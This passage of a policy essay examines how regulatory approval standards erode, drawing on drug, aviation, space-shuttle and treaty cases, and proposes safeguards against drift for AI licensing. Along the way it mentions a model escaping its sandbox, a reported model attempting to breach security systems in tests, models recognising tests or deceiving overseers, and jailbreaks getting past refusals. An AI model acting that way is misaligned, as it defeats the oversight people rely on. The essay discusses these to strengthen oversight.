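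An AI licensor would face great pressure to approve models by similarity, because developers release new ones every few months and each resembles the last. At two generations a year, AI would reach seven generations, the same number as a typical mesh, in three and a half years. Anthropic made the same kind of argument in defending Fable 5, saying it added little to what existing models could do. Anthropic may have been right about Fable, but comparison with existing models works as a standard only if those models are safe.

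### Deadlines

From the 1970s to the 1990s, critics complained that the FDA was too slow to approve drugs. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the FDA accepted targets for finishing its reviews. Since 1997 reviewers have had ten months for most drugs and six for those that could be an important advance. The fees expire unless Congress renews them every five years, so missing the targets could cost the agency money.

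*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals bunched up in the last weeks before the deadline once the law took effect. Among new drugs submitted from 1993 on, the odds of later withdrawal for safety reasons were about 5.5 times as high for those approved in the two months before a deadline as for those approved at any other time, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.3 to 27.8.

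The FDA replied that it could not reproduce the numbers. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* quotes an agency official, Douglas Throckmorton, as calling the difference between the two sets of data "considerable". Carpenter admitted some mistakes, corrected them and added newer data. Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds* reports that in the revised analysis, 15% of the 88 drugs approved just before the deadline were later withdrawn or got the FDA's most serious warning, compared with 5% of the 226 others.

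Those percentages come to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance, but if five of the 13 drugs belonged in a different category, the remaining gap easily could. The result therefore depends on how a handful of drugs are classified, which is what the two sides were arguing about. Throckmorton said the vast majority of approvals came at or just before the deadline, while Carpenter's corrected count puts only 28% there.

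Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found the same pattern over a longer period and suggested a cause. Officials settle the label warnings and the plan for managing known risks in the last stage of a review, and a deadline may cut that work short. But Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, objected that this analysis left out obvious confounding variables and contained clear errors. With cleaner data, they found that the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli worked for the FDA, which had an interest in that result, though this doesn't make the statistics wrong.

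One possible confounder is that difficult drugs take longer to review, so more of them are still waiting when the deadline approaches. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because drugs approved after the deadline should then have done at least as badly, yet they were in the safer group in the 2008 study. In 2002 Congress's auditors found that the share of new drugs withdrawn for safety had risen only slightly, from 3.1% in the eight years before the law to 3.5% in the eight years after. The deadlines clearly changed when the FDA made its decisions, but whether they made those decisions worse is still in dispute, and any effect on drugs as a whole was small.

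Carpenter and colleagues give a reason to expect the problem elsewhere. Everyone can see a missed deadline, and it may quickly lose the agency money, whereas the harm from a bad approval is uncertain and may take years to appear. An AI licensor would face the same imbalance even if its failure to respond counted as a refusal, as in the Alder example, because its staff would still have to answer to Congress for delays.

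### Letting the applicant check itself

The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorizes some of the manufacturer's employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. In 2005 it began a new program that gave manufacturers more of this authority. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) examines what happened at Boeing.

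The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017 as the twelfth variation on an airplane it had first approved in 1967. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which could push the airplane's nose down without a command from the pilots. It used only one of the two sensors that measure the angle of the nose to the oncoming air. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight before the airplane crashed into the Java Sea. Less than five months later, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after a faulty sensor triggered MCAS again. The two crashes killed 346 people.

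During development, Boeing's engineers had increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that key FAA certification engineers did not know about the change. The committee found that Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA had raised important problems inside the company but had not kept the agency adequately informed. For example, employees with FAA authority knew that in a 2012 simulator test a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and called the result catastrophic, but they did not report the test to the agency.

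The FAA had been warned about the arrangement before the MAX flew. In 2015 it settled 13 investigations of Boeing, and the settlement required the two people in charge of Boeing's certification unit not to "advocate" for the company. In a survey of FAA aircraft certification staff in early 2020, 54% said the agency did not delegate work appropriately, and 56% thought outside influence was affecting safety. The staff answered after both crashes, so hindsight may have influenced some of their answers.

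Boeing and the FAA have both suggested that the certification followed the rules. The committee took this as evidence that the rules were flawed. Their account is also consistent with erosion of the standards, because the written safety requirements stayed demanding while the people who judged compliance increasingly worked for the applicant.

The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report and examined delegation only at Boeing. They also blamed the FAA and Boeing's management and engineering. Delegation is much older than the MAX, and flying became extremely safe under it. From February 2009 to January 2025, no crash on a major American passenger airline or one of its regional partners killed more than one person. Delegation seems to work when the regulator has enough expertise to notice what the company leaves out. A new AI agency would start without that expertise, and in OpenAI's proposal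 for training runs, the reviewers are the company's own managers.

### Getting used to warning signs

Two booster rockets helped lift the space shuttle off the ground. Each was built in sections, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the sections against hot gas. The gas was never supposed to touch the O-rings, but on the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, it burned away 0.053 inches of one.

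The sociologist Diane Vaughan describes what followed in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Engineers at NASA and its contractor, Morton Thiokol, investigated the damage and found in a test that an O-ring would still seal after losing 0.095 inches. They concluded the damage was an acceptable risk. When later flights came back with burned O-rings, the engineers compared the damage with what they had already accepted. After an O-ring burned through in 1985, NASA formally required the problem to be resolved before another launch, then waived the requirement for each later flight.

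The forecast for Challenger's launch on 28 January 1986 was far colder than for any earlier launch. Thiokol's engineers advised against launching, and NASA officials challenged their evidence. The engineers had looked mainly at flights with damaged O-rings, which included warm days as well as cold ones, so the effect of cold was hard to see. Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. The O-rings failed, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The presidential commission later included the undamaged flights and found O-ring damage on all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones.

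Vaughan calls this process the normalization of deviance. In her account, NASA's managers followed their own rules at every step and did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives, and each decision looked reasonable next to the previous one. Some of the people involved disagreed, including Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who had opposed the launch and who blamed pressure from managers. The two explanations are compatible, since pressure to keep a schedule makes it easier to accept one more anomaly. Investigators of the 2003 Columbia accident found that NASA had come to accept foam striking the shuttle in much the same way.

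The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission, objected to the claim that an O-ring burned a third of the way through had a safety factor of three. Engineers had not designed the O-rings to burn, so any burning meant that they did not understand the joint. The shuttle's record of 24 flights without a disaster could not make up for this lack of understanding, because by the rule of three it is compatible with a failure rate as high as about 12% per flight.

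The burden of proof also moved without anyone changing a rule. Thiokol's engineers told the commission that NASA normally made them prove a launch was safe, but that night they felt they had to prove it was unsafe. The burden could shift the same way in AI licensing. Suppose a model tries to escape its sandbox during a test, fails, and receives a license after a small fix. When the next model does the same, its developer can point out that the licensor has already accepted this behavior.

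### Exemptions for whaling and for methyl bromide

Defining the exceptions in the law and leaving officials little to decide could avoid these problems, depending on who interprets the exceptions.

The whaling convention of 1946 lets any government issue permits to kill whales for scientific research, under whatever conditions that government "thinks fit". It requires whalers to process the carcasses as far as practicable, so selling the meat is legal. A worldwide moratorium on commercial whaling took effect in the mid-1980s. In 1987 Japan began issuing research permits for the Antarctic, at first for about 300 minke whales a year. In 2005 it raised the target to about 850 minke whales and added fin and humpback whales. The convention's scientific committee could criticize Japan's plans but could not stop them.

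Australia sued, and in March 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled against Japan by 12 votes to 4. The court examined whether the program's design and methods were reasonable for its stated aims, and held that a government's own opinion doesn't settle whether a program is for scientific research. Japan had killed about 3,600 minke whales in the second program but could point to only two peer-reviewed papers from it. Its catch had also fallen far below the target of 850 minke whales, to 103 in one season, yet it kept the same aims, which suggested that the research had never needed 850.

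By then whalers had used the exemption for 27 years and killed more than 10,000 minke whales in the Antarctic. Japan skipped one season, returned with a new research program to kill 333 whales a year, and left the whaling commission in 2019 to hunt commercially in its own waters. A similar clause in an AI ban might exempt "safety research" and let each government decide what qualifies. A company could then train a very capable model to study its safety and sell its output.

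The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, handled an exception more successfully. Farmers used methyl bromide to kill pests in soil, and rich countries agreed to stop using it by 2005 except for "critical uses". To get an exemption, a country must show that losing the chemical would seriously disrupt a market and that no technically and economically feasible alternative exists. It must also minimize emissions, use up existing stocks and look for substitutes. A technical committee reviews each request, and the member countries then jointly decide how many tons to allow. The allowance usually lasts one year, so the exemption works like a temporary license.

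The approved amounts were large at first. For 2005, the United States was allowed to use about 9,550 metric tons, 37% of what it had used in 1991, after a dispute that all the members held an extra meeting to settle. The amount then fell every year, to about 235 tons in 2016, and the United States requested none for 2017.

The same treaty also exempts methyl bromide used to fumigate goods for quarantine or before shipping. Countries may use any amount for these purposes without asking the other members. This use has stayed at roughly 10,000 tons a year worldwide.

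| | Research whaling | Methyl bromide: critical uses | Methyl bromide: quarantine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what qualifies | The whalers' own government | All members, after technical review | The government of the country that uses it |
| Limit on quantity | Set by that government | Set for each country | None |
| Duration | Set by that government | Usually one year | Indefinite |
| Must show there is no alternative | No | Yes | No |
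| Trend | Target rose from 300 to 850 | American use fell by 98%, then to zero | Roughly flat |

Joint decisions and yearly expiry probably explain part of the difference. A country that did nothing lost its critical-use exemption, and every new request had to be justified against alternatives that other countries had already adopted. Neither condition applied to whaling permits. The difference also arose because farmers found good substitutes, while quarantine officials have fewer options and often have to follow the importing country's rules.

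The lesson from methyl bromide is hard to apply to AI. A strawberry grower with a substitute no longer needs methyl bromide, but a company allowed to build a powerful model will usually want to build a stronger one, so yearly expiry alone would not make the requests shrink. The limit would have to fall, or at least stay the same, while demand rose.

### When a standard becomes too strict

Critics of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission describe a standard that tightened over time. The commission did not authorize construction of any new American reactor between 1978 and 2012. Jack Devanney argues in *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* (2020) that one cause is the rule that radiation doses must be "as low as reasonably achievable". Whenever nuclear power becomes cheaper than its competitors, a plant can afford more protection, so regulators can reasonably demand it, and the saving disappears.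 Officials also have little reason to resist stricter requirements, because they get blamed for accidents but not for reactors that were never built.

Refusing to approve reactors can lead to more deaths, because utilities then burn more coal and gas. Kharecha and Hansen (2013) estimated that nuclear power prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution worldwide between 1971 and 2009. Every reactor stopped by excessive caution would have prevented more.

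Defenders of the commission reply that hardly anyone asked it for a license. American utilities started to cancel reactor orders in the mid-1970s, as electricity demand grew more slowly and interest rates rose, and for almost 30 years none of them applied to build a new reactor. After they began applying again, the commission licensed 14 large reactors between 2012 and 2018. Utilities have finished only two of them, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The other 12 failed for commercial reasons, such as cheap natural gas and the bankruptcy of Westinghouse, which designed several of them.

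The critics can answer that strict rules made reactors too expensive to be worth applying to build. This is partly true, though the extent is hard to determine. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) attributes most of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 to indirect expenses such as engineering and supervision, and finds that productivity on building sites was far below what the industry expected. Some of the extra engineering was a response to safety rules. Regulation probably raised costs substantially without being the only reason construction stopped.

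A standard can also weaken because it was too strict at first. Complaints about slow drug approvals led to the FDA's deadlines, and in May 2025 an executive order required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months. If an AI licensor held up cancer-detection software for years, companies and patients would have a good case for reform, and the reform might also loosen the rules for dangerous systems. Exempting clearly harmless systems from the start would remove much of that pressure.

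### How far the cases apply to AI

Most of these cases are well known because something went wrong, so they don't show how often approval standards weaken. The record of hip devices as a whole looks much better than the ASR XL's. Of 2,118 hip devices approved in the United States between 1976 and 2020, manufacturers recalled 34 for design faults. To estimate how often standards weaken, a researcher would have to pick licensing systems at random and compare each one's original requirements with its requirements decades later.

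Disasters also make earlier warnings look clearer than they were. Investigators of the MAX and Challenger accidents searched thousands of documents already knowing which warnings mattered. A similar search at an airline or space agency with no accidents would probably turn up burned parts, waivers and unhappy engineers too.

The cases are still good evidence that a standard can weaken without anyone deciding to weaken it. The FAA and NASA had more experience than any AI licensor will have for years, and most of the people involved seem to have believed they were keeping to the standard. Such weakening is worth guarding against under a superintelligence ban even if it is fairly rare, because a single false approval could be catastrophic.

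The main difference is that these licensors found out about their mistakes and could act on them. Joint registries recorded hip implant failures. The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months, and NASA stopped shuttle flights for more than two and a half years after the Challenger disaster. An AI licensor may have no such record of failures, because a model that deceives its overseers doesn't show up in the statistics, and it could not correct its standard after a permanent loss of control.

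AI has one practical advantage, which is that a licensor can keep a copy of every model it has approved and run this year's tests on it to see whether it would still pass. The ASR XL never had a clinical trial, and no one can go back to 2008 to run one.

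## Keeping an AI approval standard from weakening

No government has licensed AI models long enough to show whether its standard would weaken. But Anthropic and OpenAI have published safety standards for their own models since 2023 and changed them several times, and the European Union has postponed part of its AI Act. People disagree about whether these changes were erosion or reasonable corrections.

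### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) promised to stop making its models more capable, or to delay releasing them, whenever it couldn't keep up with its own safety procedures. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called this promise perhaps the most notable part of the policy, but it dropped the promise in version 3.0.

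| | September 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What if safeguards aren't ready? | Anthropic pauses or delays | It must delay its most capable models only if it has a clear lead, or if its close competitors all have strong safeguards |
| Can it justify a risk by pointing to competitors? | Only in an "extreme emergency" | Yes, if its board and its oversight trust approve |
| Must it adopt the strictest safeguards alone? | Yes, once it has defined them | No, they are recommendations for the whole industry |
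| Must it regularly publish an overall assessment of risk? | No | Yes, every three to six months |

If Anthropic delays a model because it has a lead over competitors, the July edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lets it resume once the lead is gone, even if the risk is no better contained.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its tests were no longer conclusive. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the results could no longer show that the risk was low, but they didn't show that it was high either. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development.

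In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund say they disliked the change at first but came to see it more favorably. They think honesty about what a company will do is better than a promise it won't keep, and they note that Anthropic didn't lower any existing safeguard. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could force an expensive pause.

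But Anthropic gave up the promise before it had been tested. By its own account, the situation it feared, pausing while reckless competitors went ahead, had not yet arisen. The exception for competitors had also widened in stages. In 2023 it covered an emergency caused by "a clearly bad actor". In 2024 Anthropic extended it to any developer about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and in 2026 made it the normal case.

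Smaller changes also loosened Anthropic's rules. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late, then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, according to Anthropic's version history. In May 2025, the month it first applied its stricter security standard to a model, it dropped the requirement that the standard stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the model. Anthropic gave a plausible reason for each change. It said that rushing made the tests worse, and that the dangers in question didn't depend on an insider stealing the model.

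In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Anthropic may now train some models that the policy's 2023 version would have stopped, so for a licensor's purposes the standard has eroded, whatever the company's motives.

Anthropic's main reason wouldn't justify the same change in a national licensing law, because the law would also stop Anthropic's domestic competitors. Governments could still make the same argument about rival countries. Unclear tests would remain a problem under any law, but licensing resolves unclear cases against the applicant.

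### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous abilities into levels, the highest of which is Critical. A model reaches Critical for hacking if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The table compares what OpenAI promised to do at that level with what it did when GPT-6 Astra reached it.

| | Further development | Release |
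|---|---|---|
| December 2023 text | Only if safeguards reduce the risk to "high" or lower | Only if safeguards reduce the risk to "medium" or lower |
| April 2025 text | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards for this level | Only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Astra, August and September 2026 | Some work paused, some continued under new controls | Released, with the most advanced hacking abilities limited to a small group |

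OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated the risk that remained after safeguards, while its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model's ability and then assesses whether the safeguards are good enough. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would also consider releasing a critical-risk model if a competitor had already released a similar one.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It also stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest training run until 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) both placed Astra at the Critical level and announced that OpenAI's safeguards were good enough for release, which began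 two days later.

OpenAI can reasonably say that the framework worked. The company delayed valuable research, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. In OpenAI's simulated tests based on the Hugging Face attack, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to break into the surrounding security systems 56% of the time. Astra never did, though a model that recognized the tests would get the same result. The 2023 text might also have allowed the release if the safeguards had reduced the risk to medium.

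It is hard to tell whether OpenAI's 2025 requirements are weaker than its 2023 ones. The 2023 text defined "medium" for each kind of risk, while the 2025 phrase "sufficiently minimize" leaves much more to judgment. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the new requirements as stronger. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI assumes layers of ordinary safeguards will probably be enough even at the Critical level. In tests where people tried to get around its refusals, Astra failed to refuse about one hacking request in twelve. OpenAI has separate filters to catch such requests, but it set no public limit in advance on how many could get through.

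The timing is the main concern. OpenAI worked out the safeguards for Critical models within 25 days, while some work on Astra continued, and then judged that Astra met them. This may have complied with the 2025 text, since OpenAI hadn't yet formally classified Astra as Critical. But OpenAI wrote the detailed standard, applied it and stood to profit from the result.

By 18 August OpenAI was also rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for these assessments, but OpenAI disputes this (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026).

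### The European postponement

The EU's duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The law also postponed duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year to August 2028.

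Supporters of the delay argued that companies would have had to spend money guessing how to comply, because the European standards bodies were late with the technical standards that would tell them. The amending law also tightened some rules by adding bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material.

But the delay rewarded companies that hadn't prepared, and it showed that a deadline can move if enough people miss it. The Act also mostly exempts systems already on the market when its duties begin, unless their makers change them significantly, so a later start probably leaves more systems permanently exempt.

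The postponement was defensible for hiring software, which companies could keep selling while they waited for the technical standards. Under a superintelligence ban, capable systems should stay illegal until the licensor finishes its approval standard.

### What each safeguard prevents, and what it costs

A licensor that sets numerical limits before an application arrives can't adjust them to suit the result. For example, it might refuse any model that escapes a standard sandbox more than once in 3,000 attempts. But numerical limits go out of date. Anthropic stopped prescribing specific tests in 2024 because its best tests kept changing, and it revised its threshold for automated AI research three times between February and July 2026. The licensor should publish the limits but keep some of the tests secret.

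Requiring more votes to loosen a standard than to tighten it makes lobbying much less likely to succeed, though it doesn't stop determined lobbying. Suppose each of a commission's nine members independently has a 50% chance of supporting a proposal to loosen the standard. The proposal passes half the time if it needs five votes, but only 9% of the time if it needs seven. If lobbying raises each member's chance of support to 70%, the proposal passes 90% of the time with five votes and 46% with seven. The higher requirement also makes a standard that is too strict harder to correct, and it doesn't help if reviewers interpret the same words more generously. Anthropic's policy has no such asymmetry, since its board approves every change the same way.

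A licensor that publishes its reasons makes it easier for others to notice when it interprets the standard generously. If it has to explain why it accepted weak evidence, a critic can compare the explanation with one from three years earlier. Outsiders can trace much of the history of Anthropic's policy only because the company publishes a log of changes. Writing reasons takes time, and publishing some details would help attackers or competitors. Anthropic says it will disclose every redaction in its public risk reports and try to explain each one briefly, which would be a sensible minimum for a licensor.

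Expiry dates stop a license granted under an old standard from lasting forever, but they create a lot of work. If a licensor approves 20 models a year and each stays in use for four years, two-year licenses add 20 renewals a year and one-year licenses add 60. Overworked reviewers may then approve renewals without reading them, so models that meet only the old standard would stay licensed. Brundage and colleagues suggest limiting the work through periodic in-depth assessments of things that change slowly, such as management, extra reviews after a new release or serious incident, and automated monitoring of the rest.

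Automatic suspension after an incident keeps a licensor from getting used to warning signs, the way NASA got used to damaged O-rings. OpenAI's internal monitoring already works a little like this. If it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A licensing law could apply the same principle to released models and let only the licensor lift the suspension. False alarms would interrupt hospitals and businesses that rely on the model. Developers would also have a reason to hide incidents, so the law should punish concealment much more severely than the incident itself.

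An independent appeal protects applicants from a licensor that favors their competitors or wants to punish them. But if only rejected applicants can appeal, every successful appeal makes the standard more lenient, and reviewers will learn that only refusals get challenged. A public advocate with access to the confidential evidence should be able to appeal against approvals too. Anthropic's oversight trust has a limited version of this power, since it can demand an outside review of a risk report. Judges may not understand the evidence, and appeals cause delay, so the model should stay off while an appeal against its approval is pending.

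Finally, a law can forbid approving a model only because it resembles one already approved, which would block the chain of small steps that led to the ASR XL hip. Anthropic had a similar rule in 2023, when it wrote that "just because other language models pose a catastrophic risk" didn't make it acceptable for its own models to do so. The 2025 and 2026 editions of the two companies' policies let them take competitors into account. A ban on approval by similarity means repeating tests on models that barely differ. A developer could reuse evidence that still applies, such as a recent inspection of its data center, but the licensor should compare the new model's test results with a fixed limit, not the last model's results.

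### How to check for drift

None of these safeguards tells a licensor whether its standard has already weakened. It can find out by having new reviewers decide old cases:

1. The licensor keeps a random sample of each year's applications, with all the evidence, the decision and the reasons. An outside archive holds the copies so that nobody can edit them.
2. Several years later, the archive removes the names, dates and decisions, and mixes the old applications with current ones.
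3. Reviewers who never saw the old applications judge them as they would judge any others today.
4. The archive counts how many refusals became approvals and how many approvals became refusals.
5. An outside panel examines each changed decision. If new evidence explains it, the licensor has learned something. If not, the standard has probably moved.

Suppose the sample contains 100 applications, of which the licensor originally approved 60. The new reviewers approve 12 that the licensor refused and refuse 3 that it approved, so the number of approvals rises to 69. If the standard hadn't changed, the reversals should go about equally in both directions, and a split at least as lopsided toward approval as 12 to 3 would happen by chance about 2% of the time.

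A licensor for the largest models might take five years to collect 100 applications. With only 20, it could expect about three reversals, and there would be a one-in-eight chance that all three went from denial to approval even if the standard had not weakened. To get more information, it could give each application to several reviewers or add invented applications with deliberate flaws.

Reviewers will also recognize some old applications, because an AI model from five years ago is obviously old. They may approve these applications because much stronger models are now common, which is the drift the check is meant to detect. But they may also judge them more strictly if they suspect a test. The panel should ask reviewers to explain their decisions before telling them which applications were old.

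Storing the evidence creates a theft risk, because the archive would hold some models that the licensor had refused as too dangerous, and a thief would want those most. The archive could delete the refused models' weights and keep only the test records, but then nobody could run new tests on those models.

### Warning signs between checks

A licensor can't repeat the drift check every month, so it should also publish statistics that might reveal a problem earlier. Any warning sign in these statistics can have an innocent explanation.

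| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | How to tell the difference |
|---|---|---|
| The approval rate rises | Weak applicants have stopped applying | Have new reviewers judge old applications |
| The licensor waives more conditions | The conditions are out of date | See whether it openly amends them or keeps waiving them |
| Reviews get shorter | Reviewers have better tools | Plant flaws in some applications and count how many they find |
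| Managers overrule reviewers more often | New reviewers are too cautious | Ask outside experts to judge the disputed cases |
| Developers report fewer incidents | The models are safer | Compare the reports with surprise inspections |
| A requirement changes just before someone must meet it | People notice flaws when they try to comply | Check whether anyone had pointed out the flaw earlier |

The approval rate is especially easy to misread. If 60 of 100 applications deserve approval and 30 of the other 40 applicants give up, the rate rises from 60% to 86% without any change in the standard. The rate could also stay at 60% while the standard fell, if applications got worse too.

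The changes at Anthropic and in Europe fit the last row of the table. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the month it first had to meet that standard, and the EU moved its deadline with six days left. The innocent explanation is fairly strong in Europe's case, since the delays in writing the technical standards were public long before the deadline.

### When a strict rule is a mistake

The simplest protection against erosion is a one-way ratchet, under which officials may tighten the standard but never loosen it. But if they made the standard too strict by mistake, the mistake would be permanent. In 2023 Anthropic planned to require stronger safeguards for any model that showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without help. A year later, it decided that abilities at that level didn't need those safeguards and used the threshold only to prompt further tests. Under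 a ratchet, it would have had to keep the original rule even if the change was right.

A rule that is too strict can also weaken enforcement. If officials must shut down a large company when they find that its model has crossed a threshold, they will look for reasons not to make that finding, just as the old policy gave Anthropic a reason to avoid one. The licensor would then apply the rule less and less, even though its text stayed just as strict.

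Even so, a licensor shouldn't drop a requirement just because it is probably useless. Suppose a requirement costs $50 million a year and has a 90% chance of being useless. If it is useful, it has a 1% chance each year of preventing a dangerous release. The expected benefit is then

10% × 1% × cost of a dangerous release

which exceeds $50 million if a dangerous release would cost more than $50 billion. Loss of control to a superintelligence would cost far more than that, whereas most failures of a grammar checker would cost far less. The law could therefore make it hard to loosen requirements that protect against loss of control, and let officials remove the others by an ordinary vote. An emergency rule that officials write in a few days could expire after two years unless they confirm it, because rules written in a hurry are more likely to contain mistakes.

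Before dropping an important requirement, the licensor could keep it for another year and record each case in which it changes a decision. If it never does, the requirement may be unnecessary. But one year is weak evidence, because with only 20 applications, a requirement that normally changes about one decision in seven could change none by chance.
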